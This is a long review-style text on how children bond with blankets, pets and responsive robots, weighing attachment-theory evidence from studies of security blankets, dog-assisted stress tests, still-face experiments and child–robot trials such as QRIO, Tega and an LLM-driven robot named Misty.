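Ainsworth suspected that only a child who was secure with a person could transfer some of that attachment to a substitute object. If she was right, attachment theory could explain a bond with something wholly unresponsive, which critics said it could not. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues tested her idea by putting 66 Dutch two-year-olds through the Strange Situation. Among the 60 with complete results, 19 of the 47 secure children and six of the 13 insecure children had an attachment object. Secure girls were less likely than insecure girls to have one, while the boys showed the opposite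 trend, but these subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions.

*Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004) also found no connection between attachment to a blanket and security with the mother. After the Strange Situation, the researchers left 67 toddlers and their blankets in a new playroom with a stranger. Toddlers who were avoidant with their mothers but attached to their blankets stayed longest. The researchers suggest that these children may have relied on the blanket to keep their distress down. Avoidant children often hide distress, so a long stay does not prove they were calm. But avoidance alone cannot explain the longer stays, because avoidant toddlers without a blanket attachment did not stay as long.

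If the object replaces an absent parent, children who spend more time apart from their parents should be more likely to have one. Fortuna and colleagues tested this in their survey of 1,122 pairs of Israeli three-year-old twins, nearly all of whom attended childcare. Of the children who stayed for the full day, 35.6 per cent had been attached to an object, compared with 27.3 per cent of those who stayed for half a day. The difference fits the theory, but hours in childcare explained very little of why some children had an object.

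Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them with identical twins helps to separate the effects of genes and environment. When one identical twin had an attachment object, the other had one too in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for same-sex fraternal twins and 62 per cent for opposite-sex fraternal twins. From these figures, the researchers estimated that genes accounted for 48 per cent of the variation between children and the environment that twins share for another 48 per cent. Childcare hours made up only 2.2 per cent of that shared-environment effect. The researchers suggest that the genetic effect may reflect inherited differences in how easily children become stressed. Each mother answered for both of her twins, which could have made pairs look more alike than they were.

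Whether children become attached to a soft object may depend partly on how their families put them to bed, which varies between cultures. Winnicott considered transitional phenomena universal, but not every child becomes attached to a particular soft object. *Security Objects* reports that 60 per cent of American children have at least a mild attachment to one, and 32 per cent have a strong attachment. The figures for the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden are similar, while far fewer Korean children have such attachments. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite cross-cultural research suggesting that children hardly ever become attached to an object where caregivers are always available, even at night. A survey of 275 mothers, *Parenting practices that limit transitional object use* (2004), found the same tendency among families who breastfed, slept beside their children and held them as they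 fell asleep. These mothers had chosen an unusual style of parenting and may differ from others in many ways, but Bowlby's theory predicts this pattern.

Tsukakoshi (2022), in *A Study of young children’s utilization of transitional object and imaginary object*, surveyed the parents of Japanese kindergarten pupils and the staff of homes for children who could not live with their families. The children in the homes tended to have fewer comfort objects than the kindergarten pupils, the opposite of what we would expect if a parent's absence alone created the need for one. Tsukakoshi could not explain the difference, but the staff may have known less than a parent would about what each child took to bed.

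Winnicott wrote in his paper that a blanket could comfort a baby only while the baby kept a good inner image of the person who cared for him, and that if care failed for long enough, the blanket would lose its meaning too. If so, a comfort object may not have to respond, because it stands for care the child has already received from a responsive adult.

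## What a living pet does for a child

A blanket comforts a child without doing anything, but a dog gets up when she comes home from school, leans against her on the sofa and walks away when it has had enough. It also has to be fed, even when she doesn't feel like it. Pets let researchers study how children bond with something that responds to them but is neither a person nor a machine.

Most of the evidence concerns dogs and primary-school-age children. In the studies that Groenewoud and colleagues reviewed, children generally reported the strongest bonds with dogs, then cats, and the weakest with fish.

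### Pets and the four markers

Bowlby and Ainsworth did not consider animals when they developed attachment theory, as Beetz and colleagues note, so later researchers have had to apply its markers to pets. Proximity maintenance, one of these markers, is easy to see but hard to interpret. A girl and her dog may spend every evening together because the dog follows her, so an observer would have to notice who moves towards whom.

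A very small British study in Groenewoud's review provides evidence that a pet can be both a safe haven and a secure base for the same child. It followed eight foster children aged 10 to 16 for six months, using interviews and diaries. Seven described the family dog as a safe haven, and for five it was also a secure base. Its company gave them confidence, and they felt safer at night if it slept close by. These children had unusual histories, and nobody tested whether they behaved as they said.

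There is little other evidence that pets act as a secure base for children. *Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs* (Reilly, Somerville and Hecht, 2024) cites an Australian study of 727 children aged 10 to 12. Those who walked their dog were more independent and more likely to play outside, but parents who let a child walk the dog probably let the child do other things alone too, which could explain the difference.

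Separation distress is ambiguous for a different reason. Hawkins and Williams (2017) point out in *Childhood Attachment to Pets* that a child parted from a pet may be worried about the pet rather than feeling less safe. A boy who cries at the boarding kennels may want his dog's protection, or he may worry that nobody there knows the dog hates thunder. Only the first would be a sign of attachment. Grief after a pet's death is ambiguous in the same way.

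Groenewoud and colleagues accept that a bond with a pet can meet all four criteria, but surveys seldom show how many a particular bond meets. Hawkins and Williams gave a nine-statement attachment scale to 1,217 Scottish schoolchildren, mostly aged 7 to 12. A third of them had no pet but could still get an attachment score, because they could agree that they considered their pet a friend "or would if I had one". The scale also measures affection for pets, which most of the children clearly had, but not secure base behaviour.

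### Comforting the child and needing care

A pet can comfort a child, but it also depends on her family for food, exercise and protection. Many pets have babyish features, and Hawkins and Williams describe evidence that these prompt people to nurture an animal and talk to it as they would to an infant. In their survey, children who reported more caring behaviour towards animals also had higher attachment scores. The researchers infer that looking after a pet helps a child become attached to it, but they surveyed the children only once, so children who already loved their pets may have done more for them. Older children reported more caring behaviour than younger ones but no stronger attachment, which suggests that the two can develop separately.

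A pet may also not want what the child wants. In *Glucocorticoid response to naturalistic interactions between children and dogs*, Gnanadesikan, Carranza and colleagues (2024) had 8- to 10-year-olds interact with an unfamiliar Labrador. In pilot sessions, some children seemed frustrated or disappointed that she would not play fetch, so the researchers began telling children beforehand that she was mellow and enjoyed belly rubs. They also reminded the children not to step on a dog or pull its tail. A child who ignores that advice can hurt the animal, and it may move away or bite.

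Researchers disagree about what to call this relationship partly because they measure different sides of it. Some ask where a child goes for comfort and find that the pet is something like an attachment figure, while others ask about feeding the pet and worrying about it and find that it is a dependant. A third group compares pets with siblings. In one study in Groenewoud's review, 31 British twelve-year-olds reported more satisfaction and less conflict with their pets than with their siblings, but similar amounts of companionship and confiding.

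The labels also carry different assumptions. An attachment figure should seem stronger and wiser than the child. A large dog might seem that way to a frightened seven-year-old, but a hamster could not. A sibling relationship goes both ways, and Reilly and colleagues say it is unclear whether dogs return the attachment that children feel. The child can still be attached, since an attachment does not have to be mutual. Hawkins and Williams take a middle position, in which pets can be supplementary attachment figures but are unlikely to do everything a parent does. This seems right for most children, and it allows for a child who both seeks comfort from a dog and cares for it when it is ill.

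Children may also find pets easier to trust than people. When researchers in Austria adapted questionnaires about human relationships for 156 children with dogs, 94 per cent were classed as securely attached to their pet, compared with the usual 60 to 65 per cent or so for attachment to people. Groenewoud and colleagues suggest that the bond may be of a different kind. Alternatively, the questions may have been too easy to answer favourably, because a dog doesn't criticise a child or break a promise.

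### The stress test with a dog, a student and a toy

Beetz and colleagues wanted to know whether boys who find it hard to take comfort from people would take it from a dog. They recruited 88 boys aged 7 to 11 from ordinary and special schools in Germany and Austria. Each boy looked at eight pictures of a child being separated from an attachment figure and said what the child would feel and do. From these stories, the researchers identified 47 boys as having avoidant or disorganized attachment, using a method designed for this age group.

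A week later, each boy took a standard stress test in an unfamiliar classroom. He had five minutes to get to know his "social supporter", which was a real dog for 24 boys, a friendly female student for 10 and a toy dog for 13. Two adults he had never met then told him the beginning of a story. He had five minutes to plan an ending, which he presented to them on camera, and then he did mental arithmetic. The student could encourage a boy but not help with the tasks. Afterwards the adults praised the boy and left, and he relaxed with his supporter.

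The researchers measured cortisol in five saliva samples from each boy. Cortisol rises under stress, but an increase may not show until 20 or 30 minutes after the event that caused it. To summarise the session, they plotted each boy's five readings over time and calculated the area between that curve and a flat line at his first reading, counting any area below the line as negative. A large total means that cortisol rose well above its starting level or stayed above it for a long time.

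| Mean cortisol (nmol/L) | Real dog (24 boys) | Student (10 boys) | Toy dog (13 boys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the supporter | 5.90 | 4.09 | 4.76 |
| Just after the test (third sample) | 9.64 | 7.56 | 8.76 |
| About 15 minutes later (fourth sample) | 5.02 | 8.02 | 7.33 |
| About 30 minutes after the test (fifth sample) | 4.46 | 6.59 | 5.98 |
| Overall increase (area, in different units) | 41.65 | 170.68 | 148.13 |

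Cortisol did not differ reliably between the groups just after the test. During recovery, it fell quickly in the boys with a real dog and stayed higher in those with a student or a toy. The dog group had lower cortisol than the toy group in the fourth and fifth samples, and a smaller overall increase. Its advantage over the student group was statistically significant only in the fifth sample and narrowly missed significance on the other two measures. The student and toy groups did not differ.

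The boys with the dog happened to start with the highest cortisol, which makes their overall increase look smaller. But their last two readings were also the lowest of any group, so the high starting point cannot explain the whole difference.

Touch was probably involved. Before the test, boys spent 27 per cent of the time in contact with the dog, 11 per cent with the toy and none with the student. Those who stroked the dog more beforehand had a larger drop in cortisol from its peak, but stroking the toy was not linked to a larger drop. The amount of contact alone does not explain the difference, because during the first part of recovery boys touched the toy about as much as the dog (21 and 22 per cent of the time), yet cortisol still fell more slowly in the boys with the toy. Beetz and colleagues did not measure oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, but they suggest that stroking a friendly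 dog releases it and that it then suppresses cortisol.

The boys did not report feeling any better with the dog than with the other supporters. Beetz and colleagues say this is because avoidant people tend to play down negative feelings. That is plausible, but the result still depends on the cortisol measurements.

All the participants were boys with insecure or disorganized attachment, so the findings may not apply to girls or to securely attached children. The comparison groups were small, especially the group of ten boys accompanied by a student. No group faced the test without support, so it is unclear whether the student and the toy helped a little, did nothing or made things worse. The dogs were trained animals that the boys had only just met, so any benefit did not require an attachment to that particular dog. *Animal-Assisted Interventions in the Classroom* summarises an earlier experiment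 by the same team, which found a similar pattern in 31 boys aged 7 to 12.

### When the dog is the child's own

Kertes and colleagues (2017) ran a similar stress test with children aged 7 to 12, this time with girls as well as boys and with the family's own dog. They randomly assigned each child to take the test with the dog, with a parent or with no support. *Children’s Relationship With Their Pet Dogs and OXTR Genotype Predict Child–Pet Interaction*, a later paper from the group, reports that children with their dog felt less stressed than children in either of the other groups. Children may have felt that a parent, like the rest of the audience, was judging their arithmetic, which a dog cannot do.

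Cortisol levels in Kertes's children did not differ significantly between the three conditions, according to *Can dogs reduce stress levels in school children?* (Meints, Brelsford and colleagues, 2022). The children still felt better, whereas Beetz's boys had lower cortisol but no improvement in how they felt.

Who started the contact seems to have mattered. Among the children with their dog, those who called it over to be stroked had lower cortisol. Children's cortisol tended to be higher when dogs hovered around or came up uninvited, as Kertes explained in Medical Xpress' *Pet dogs help kids feel less stressed, study finds* (2017). An uninvited dog may bother a child who is trying to do sums, but dogs may also approach children who are already upset, or calmer children may find it easier to call a dog. In any case, calling a dog over during a stressful test is close to seeking a safe haven,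 so this is some of the more direct evidence for that marker.

If attachment to a particular dog is what calms a child, her own dog should calm her more than a stranger's. Gnanadesikan and colleagues tested this with 55 children, who visited their laboratory up to three times and spent 25 minutes each time with their own dog, an unfamiliar Labrador or a box of toys that included Lego and puzzles. The children did not take a stress test. Cortisol fell in all three conditions, but it fell most with the Labrador, and by nearly the same amount with the child's own dog as with the toys.

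The Labrador lay still to be stroked, whereas the family dogs ran around and so did the children. Adjusting for the children's movement did not change the overall pattern, but it made the difference between the Labrador and the family dogs less certain. Children also arrived with higher cortisol on the Labrador days, perhaps because they were excited, so their levels had further to fall. The experiment suggests that in ordinary play a child's bond with her own dog has little extra effect on cortisol, but it doesn't prove that a strange dog is more comforting. Children with stronger bonds to animals had larger drops in cortisol, but this was clearest with the Labrador, which fits a general liking for dogs better than attachment to one.

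### Calming, exciting or neither

A dog can also raise a child's cortisol. Schretzmayer, Kotrschal and Beetz (2017), in *Minor Immediate Effects of a Dog on Children’s Reading Performance and Physiology*, tested 36 weak readers aged nine and ten in Vienna in two sessions a week apart, one with a dog and one without. In the first session, children with the dog made fewer nervous movements than those without it, but their cortisol was no different. In the second, children with the dog had a higher cortisol response and scratched and fidgeted with themselves more. The dog had no detectable effect on heart rate within either session. Cortisol rises with pleasant excitement as well as fear, so these children may have been excited rather than afraid.

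Regular visits over several weeks gave clearer results. Meints and colleagues ran randomised trials in British schools in which some children had 20-minute sessions with a dog twice a week for four weeks, while others had relaxation sessions or no sessions. Among 90 children aged eight and nine in mainstream schools, background cortisol rose over the term in the relaxation and untreated groups but not in the dog group. Among 44 children with special educational needs, it fell in the dog group and did not change in the others. These results are encouraging, but each dog came with a handler, so the children also met a new person.

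A dog's moment-to-moment behavior seems to matter less than one might expect. *Behavioral Predictors of Adolescent Anxiety During Therapy Dog Interactions* (Mason, Dowling-Guyer and colleagues, 2026) analyzed video of 50 teenagers, many of them socially anxious, who took the stress test with a therapy dog. The study examined eight dog behaviors, including sniffing the teenager and tail wagging, and nine teenager behaviors, including smiling and talking to the dog. Most of these behaviors had no relationship with how anxious the teenagers became or how well they recovered. Half of the teenagers were not allowed to touch the dog, and the analysis left out touching, so it could have missed a benefit from stroking the dog.

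### Pet bonds and psychosocial health

Laboratory sessions last an hour at most, but a child may live with a dog for ten years. Groenewoud and colleagues looked for longer-term benefits in 29 studies of children under 18 and their family pets. Children with stronger bonds to their pets tended to have more empathy, a better quality of life and better ways of coping with stress. The evidence on social skills was inconsistent. Individual studies found no link with self-esteem, independence or anxiety.

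Even the positive findings vary with the child's age and sex and with the questionnaire used. In an American study, a stronger bond with a pet was associated with more empathy in kindergarten and fifth grade but with less empathy among boys in second grade. Two Canadian studies used different bonding scales, and only one found a link with empathy.

Close bonds with pets do not seem to be mainly a substitute for good relationships with people. In two American studies, children who were more secure with their parents had stronger bonds with the family dog, although the link was weak in one. American teenagers with closer bonds to pets were less lonely and had more people in their support networks. But teenagers who counted more animals in those networks were less satisfied with the support they got from people, and in one study children of single parents had stronger bonds with dogs.

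Nearly all of this research is observational, and 26 of the 29 studies were surveys or other one-time measurements. This makes it hard to tell whether closeness to a dog increases a child's empathy, because a child who is already empathetic may be more likely to become close to a dog. Reilly and colleagues argue that the quality of the bond matters more than owning a dog, but much of their evidence has the same weakness.

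### Which benefits need a living animal?

*The Influence of Interactions with Dogs on Affect, Anxiety, and Arousal* (2018), by Molly Crossman and colleagues at Yale, compared a dog with an object that was also pleasant to touch, which helps separate the effect of the dog from the effect of its soft fur. After a stress test, 78 children aged 10 to 13 spent time with the dog, spent time with the object or just waited. The object was a soft, heavy blanket, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Stressed?*. The dog and the blanket reduced anxiety about equally, and both worked better than waiting. Children who spent time with the dog were also in a better mood than those in the other two groups, but none of the three conditions had a distinct effect on cortisol.

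Something soft to hold may therefore be enough to relieve anxiety, at least after a mild fright. It doesn't seem to be enough to cheer a child up, but a friendly dog is. Beetz's comparison with a toy suggests that faster recovery from stress might also depend on a living animal. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* describes a similar comparison, in which 223 students had to stroke either a dog or a dog-sized teddy bear throughout a stress test. Those with the dog had lower blood pressure and less anxiety. But the students were not children, and neither comparison used a toy that the person already loved.

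The effect of company alone is harder to isolate. Children in Kertes's study felt less stressed with a dog than with a parent, so having any familiar companion in the room was not enough to produce the effect. The dog could have helped because it was warm, because it amused them or because it could not judge them, though a toy cannot judge a child either.

The benefits that most clearly need a living animal come from its demands. Children with dogs get more exercise, according to Reilly and colleagues, and a dog has to be walked even in the rain. A child who forgets to feed a rabbit leaves a real animal hungry, and one who squeezes a kitten too hard learns from its reaction that it has had enough. Hawkins and Williams believe that children practise taking another creature's point of view when they look after a pet. They cite evidence that people who did more pet care in childhood have more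 humane attitudes to animals, but they also mention similar results for virtual pets, so a child may learn some of this from a creature that cannot suffer.

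## What changes when a thing responds to the child

A dog responds to a child, but it is also warm, furry and alive, so research on dogs cannot isolate the effect of the response itself. To isolate that effect, researchers need an experiment in which the same person or object responds to some children but not to others, or responds and then stops.

AI companions also respond in more than one way. A talking bear may answer a four-year-old within a couple of seconds, mention the birthday party she told it about last week and say it has missed her. If she becomes fond of the bear, the reason could be its timely response, its memory of the party or the need it expresses by saying it missed her. Of these, researchers have tested timely response most thoroughly, mainly with babies.

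### When a mother stops responding

In 1975 the psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues described what happens when a mother suddenly stops reacting to her baby. After three minutes with an expressionless mother, the baby "rapidly sobers and grows wary" (quoted by the Gottman Institute). Babies typically try several times to get a reaction, then look solemn, turn away and withdraw. *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) counted more than 80 studies that had used this "still-face" procedure.

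Vreden, Ndyareeba and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, tested 138 babies of about ten months in a British city and at one rural and one urban site in Uganda. Each mother played with her baby for two minutes without toys. For the next minute she looked at the baby's forehead with a neutral expression and did not touch or respond to the baby. Then she started playing again. At all three sites, babies looked at their mothers less and showed less pleasure when their mothers stopped responding. Those in Britain and urban Uganda also became more distressed, but those in rural Uganda did not.

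Ugandan mothers mostly carry their babies on their backs while they work, so babies in the villages may expect less face-to-face play and miss it less. They may also have learned to show less distress. Vreden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which babies in rural Bolivia did not show the usual reaction at all. But *Universality without uniformity* reports that three-month-olds in rural Ecuador reduced their looking at an unresponsive experimenter more than babies in the German city of Münster did.

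A still-faced mother stops smiling, talking and touching as well as responding, so the baby could be reacting to any of these changes. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a stricter test. A mother and baby see and hear each other over closed-circuit television, which does not disturb the timing of their exchange. The baby then watches a recording of the mother made earlier in the session. She smiles and talks as warmly as before, but she is no longer responding to the baby. According to the paper, babies' responses to such replays are further evidence that they expect a partner to react to them. If the replay comes last, the baby may be reacting to tiredness instead, so a second live conversation afterwards is a useful check.

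Toddlers also treat a live person on a screen differently from a recorded one. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* summarises studies in which children in their second year were more likely to play with and copy people on a video call than the same people in recordings that gave the same invitations. Younger babies playing peekaboo smiled and looked at their mothers as often over a video call as in the same room. A person's responses can evidently affect a small child through a screen, even when the person cannot touch the child.

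### A faceless object that reacts

The babies in these experiments were reacting to people, usually their own mothers, whose habits they already knew. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether a response has any effect when it comes from a strange object. They built a shapeless lump of brown fake fur about the size of a small dog, with a bulge at one end. They could give it eyes, a nose and ears or leave it blank, and they hid a beeper and a light inside.

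Each one-year-old sat opposite the lump for a minute. For some babies, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For others, it replayed the beeps and flashes an earlier baby had set off, so it was just as active but wasn't responding to them. The lump then turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps, and the researchers recorded where the baby looked. Babies of this age tend to follow another person's gaze. If they also follow a turning lump, they may be treating it as something that can look at things.

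The researchers scored babies by subtracting looks in the wrong direction from looks in the right direction. Babies averaged 1.35 with a responsive lump that had no face and 1.18 with an unresponsive lump that had one, both reliably above zero. With a lump that had neither a face nor responsiveness, they averaged −0.46, which was not reliably different from chance. They averaged 1.54 with a lump that had both features, not reliably higher than with a lump that had only one. With a live adult, they averaged 1.62.

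Either responsiveness or a face was therefore enough. This may help explain why children so readily attribute feelings to a silent teddy bear, which has eyes. However, before the minute began, an assistant said hello to the lump while the baby watched, and only the responsive versions answered. Some babies may have learned what the lump was like from seeing it "talk" to an adult rather than from how it reacted to them.

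In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants*, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues (2011) removed this complication, along with the fur, the face and the hidden experimenter. They showed 36 babies an abstract shape in the middle of a computer screen. For half of the babies, an eye tracker made the shape move and make a sound a fraction of a second after they looked at it. Each of the others watched a playback of what one baby in the first group had seen. After several of these movements, the shape turned towards one of two objects in the lower corners of the screen.

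Of the 18 babies whose gaze controlled the shape, 15 looked first at the object it had turned towards more often than at the other object, and only one did the opposite. In the playback group, ten babies favoured the object the shape had turned towards and seven favoured the other, which is close to chance. Both groups spent about half of the experiment looking at the shape, so the responsive version was not more eye-catching overall. Babies in the responsive group did see more of its movements, because it moved only when they were looking at it. Even so, this is about as close as anyone has come to testing the effect of a timely response alone.

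The psychologist John Watson proposed that, from about four months, babies prefer things that respond to them often but not every time (described in Beier and Carey, 2013). This preference would direct them towards people, who sometimes miss a signal, and away from their own legs, which move every time they kick.

The experiments show that a well-timed reaction can make an object seem to have attention and perhaps intentions, but they do not show attachment. Following a lump's "gaze" after a minute with it is not the same as seeking it out for comfort, and the researchers did not frighten the babies to see whether they would do that. Seeing attention in an object could be an early step towards a bond, though children also become attached to blankets, which do not react at all.

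### From babies to robots

Preschoolers notice timing in robots too. *Language Development in the Digital Age* summarises an experiment by Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues in which children aged three to five met two robots that told them about unfamiliar animals. The children were more attentive and receptive to the robot whose non-verbal behaviour depended more closely on their own. Since both robots talked and looked like characters, this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of timing. But it did not test which robot the children would want for comfort when upset.

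Van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019), in *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, reviewed 86 studies of children with robots that had some humanlike features. More responsive robots tended to make children feel closer to them and trust them more, although the review cites only two studies for each link. Half of the 86 studies had 27 children or fewer. In 53, a hidden person controlled the robot at least part of the time. In one of the studies, children regarded even an unresponsive robot as a social being.

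### Five months with QRIO

The best-known evidence that responsiveness builds a bond comes from a nursery at the University of California, San Diego. For *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (2007), Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan put QRIO, a 58-centimetre Sony robot that walked and danced, into a classroom of about a dozen toddlers. It spent 45 sessions there over five months in 2005, averaging 50 minutes each, and the children could leave the room whenever they liked.

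QRIO could do a great deal, but for the first ten sessions it did not seem responsive to the children. An operator could send it suggestions, such as a wave, but the toddler had often gone by the time the robot raised its hand. From session 11, the researchers made QRIO giggle as soon as anyone touched its head. This gave the children a simple way to get a reaction, and Tanaka and colleagues report that the giggle went on starting interactions throughout the study.

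Five students watched videos of 15 sessions and turned a dial up or down according to how good the interaction looked. Their ratings rose steadily over the first 27 sessions, fell sharply over the next 15, when the researchers made QRIO's behaviour predictable, and recovered in the last three, when they restored its full repertoire.

The first six of those 15 sessions tested dancing. QRIO played the same song 20 times in a row, with ten seconds of silence before each repeat, and the ratings dropped within minutes. In three of the sessions it followed a fixed routine that had been expensive to choreograph. In the other three it responded to motion in front of its cameras, so the children's movements could affect the dance. The responsive dance did no better than the fixed one, so a lack of response does not by itself explain why the children lost interest. For the remaining nine sessions the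 operator tried to improve the dancing, for instance by choosing when it should start and stop, but this also failed.

Repetition therefore explains the decline better than a lack of response does. The children may not have noticed that they were influencing the dance, but a giggle after a pat on the head was obvious.

The effect of the giggle is also easy to overstate. A Scientific American news report describes a dramatic increase in social activity after the researchers added it. The original paper calls it a breakthrough, but also shows that the students' ratings had begun a steady climb before session 11. The children did touch the robot's head, face, trunk and legs more often after the change, peaking around session 16. There was no comparison class with a QRIO that didn't giggle, so some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity.

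Toddlers who touch one another on purpose mostly touch the arms and hands. At first the children's touches on the robot QRIO followed no such pattern, but by the last sessions they were spread over its body almost exactly as touches between classmates were.

The researchers also left two toys in the room. One was a colourful soft toy like a teddy bear, which children of this age had often hugged before the study, but nobody hugged it with QRIO there. The other was Robby, a lifeless toy robot that resembled QRIO. The children treated Robby roughly, but never QRIO. They hugged Robby often in the early weeks, sometimes while looking at QRIO, and less as they began hugging QRIO. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the early hugs were meant for QRIO. Neither toy moved, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of QRIO's responses from that of its walking and dancing. The comparison also didn't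 include any child's own comfort object.

Some of the children's behaviour came from the caregiving system. When QRIO's battery ran low it lay down, and children covered it with a blanket and said "night-night". In the first weeks, some cried when it fell over. The researchers advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry, since the robot's reflexes protected it. The teachers taught them to be careful instead, because they did not want the children to learn that pushing others over was acceptable. A month into the study, the children seldom cried when the robot fell and would help it up, sometimes after a teacher had asked them not to. The teachers had therefore shaped some of the gentleness the researchers observed.

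The paper concludes that "long-term bonding and socialization" took place. The toddlers did come to treat QRIO more like a classmate than a toy. But we don't know whether any of them was attached to it, because the study did not test whether a hurt or frightened child would go to QRIO when a teacher was also in the room.

### A robot that remembers

QRIO giggled the same way for every child, but a companion with a memory can treat each child differently. Kory Westlund tested a robot that did this, a fluffy one called Tega, in *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots*. Tega played storytelling and conversation games with 49 children, who each met it eight times over a spring semester.

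 The sessions took place wherever there was room, including a storage closet and a book nook. Kory Westlund does not give the children's ages.

Half of the children met a "relational" Tega. It matched the pitch and speed of their speech and mirrored some of their emotions. It also mentioned what they had done together in later conversations and told them personalised stories. The other children met a Tega that was just as friendly and expressive but did none of this, so friendliness cannot explain the differences between the groups.

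Children with the relational robot said they felt closer to it, told it more about themselves and showed more positive emotion. They were more likely to say goodbye to it and to compare playing with it to playing with another child. They were also more confident that it remembered them, and often gave its relational behaviour as the reason.

Across the study, children who felt closer to Tega learned more new words and told longer stories, and these links were stronger in the relational group. Kory Westlund takes this as evidence that the relationship helped them learn. That may be true, but a talkative child could both warm to a robot more easily and learn more words.

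The experiment does not show what memory contributed. Either copying a girl's way of speaking or remembering her stories might be enough on its own to make her feel closer to a robot. Separating the two effects would take at least one more group, with a Tega that mirrored the children but had no memory.

Earlier research gives little reason to assume that memory is the feature that most strengthens a child's bond with a responsive companion. In van Straten and colleagues' 2019 review, robots that referred to shared experiences tended to seem more humanlike and hold children's attention, but their effect on closeness was less clear than the effect of robots that talked about emotions. The one study cited on trust found that repeated reminders of past meetings had no effect. The reviewers suggest that children may see a good memory as a sign of advanced technology rather than friendship. Memory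 can also backfire, since children reacted badly when a robot knew something it was not supposed to know. All of these studies date from 2017 or before, when robots could say much less about a child's past than products with large language models can.

### A robot that asks for help

The 2019 review also found that children felt closer to robots that seemed younger and less capable than themselves. Such a robot may appeal to children because it needs them, or because it seems less intimidating. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of expressed need more directly with 100 children aged 6 to 10 in Chicago.

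Each child played a treasure-hunting game on a tablet alongside Misty, a small robot that ran without a hidden operator and used a large language model to produce its replies. Child and robot took turns uncovering squares on separate grids, so how well one played did not affect the other's score. Four times during the game, either Misty's camera stopped working or the robot could not determine which square to choose.

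The researchers varied two things about how Misty handled these problems. The robot either asked for help or said it would make its own choice. It also either reported the problem in a neutral voice or said that it felt scared or stressed, with a matching voice and eyes. Each child met one of the four resulting versions, then rated how close they felt to it on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Mean closeness to the robot (0–3) | Emotional robot | Neutral robot |
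|---|---|---|
| Asked for help | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Did not ask for help | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Asking for help affected closeness only when the robot was emotional. Judging by the table, much of this difference came from the low score for the robot that announced its fear and then carried on alone. Flanagan and colleagues compare this robot to a person who constantly complains but never asks for support. The emotional robot that asked for help scored only slightly above the neutral one that did not. Claiming to have feelings therefore does not necessarily make a robot more lovable.

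Children trusted a robot that asked for help more than one that did not (2.72 against 2.43), whether or not it sounded emotional. Neither asking for help nor sounding emotional reliably changed how much support children expected from the robot. But they were keener to play again with a robot that did both than with one that did only one of these.

Most children who received a request gave practical advice, such as which square to pick. Only about half of those with the emotional robot offered it comfort, for example by telling it to take a deep breath. So the request seems to have worked without convincing every child that the robot needed comfort. Children's beliefs about what the robot could think and feel did not differ between the four versions.

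The experiment separates expressed emotion from a request for help, but it does not completely separate need from responsiveness. A child whom the robot asked for advice had something to do, and she had seen it follow her suggestion in the practice round. She may have liked influencing the robot more than being needed. A version in which the robot asked for help and then ignored the answer would distinguish these explanations, although being ignored might annoy the children.

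The researchers also told the children that the university might replace Misty with a different robot and asked whether they would care. This question comes closer to measuring separation distress than a closeness rating does. The robot's expressions of need had no detectable effect on the children's answers, which is unsurprising after about 15 minutes together.

The children felt closest to a friend (2.70), and their ratings of closeness to the robot, Misty (2.34), and to a stuffed animal or other favourite toy (2.48) did not reliably differ. But they trusted the robot more than the toy and expected more support from it. Conversation may therefore lead a child to expect help from a machine before she feels any closer to it than to a toy.

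### How long the effect lasts

Fifteen minutes is too short for an attachment to form, and even a study lasting several weeks may mostly measure novelty. Tanaka and colleagues mention a "10-hour barrier", meaning that people usually tire of a commercial robot before they have spent ten hours with it in total. QRIO was in the nursery for more than 37 hours, so the toddlers' interest lasted unusually well, though individual children may have spent less time with it. Such long observations are rare. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* identified 29 studies of robots with infants and toddlers, only one of which was long-term.

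The longest records for schoolchildren come from the University of Amsterdam's CHILDROBOT project. According to *Future friends?*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research website, the project studied more than 1,600 children aged eight and nine, some of whom had a robot at home and answered questions about it every two weeks. In one study, 321 children kept a small toy robot called Cozmo for eight weeks and became less inclined to attribute human traits to it over that time.

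A fall in anthropomorphism could weaken a child's bond with a robot. The project found that children's anthropomorphism, and their belief that a robot understands what they think, partly explain why they make friends with one. But the bond may survive the loss of these beliefs, since an eleven-year-old can keep a comfort object for years without thinking that it understands him.

Another Amsterdam analysis, *Robots as Social Companions?* (2026), drew on five rounds of questions put to 400 children aged eight and nine. It examined whether children who saw a robot as a companion later felt more "social presence", which roughly means responding to the robot as a real social partner and not noticing that it is artificial. If the two strengthened each other, a child might become more involved with the robot with each month of use.

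Support for this depended on the statistical model. The first model gave some support. Seeing the robot as a companion predicted greater social presence in the next round about half of the time, though social presence generally did not predict companionship. But some children may rate a robot highly on everything, which would link the two answers even if neither affected the other. The second model separated these lasting differences between children from changes within each child, and showed no consistent link in either direction. When a child saw the robot as more of a companion than usual, this did not reliably predict how real it would seem to that child in the next round.

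The panel study therefore provides no good evidence that children become more and more involved with the robot over time. However, it did not vary how the robot responded, so it cannot rule out this pattern with a companion that remembers more or pleads for attention. Averages across 400 families can also hide the few children who might become very attached.

Children's responses to robots also vary with age. In the 2019 review, older children were less inclined to anthropomorphize robots, and primary-school children were more critical of how a robot interacted than preschoolers were. In the Chicago experiment, older children felt less close to Misty than younger ones did, but they trusted it as much and expected as much support from it.

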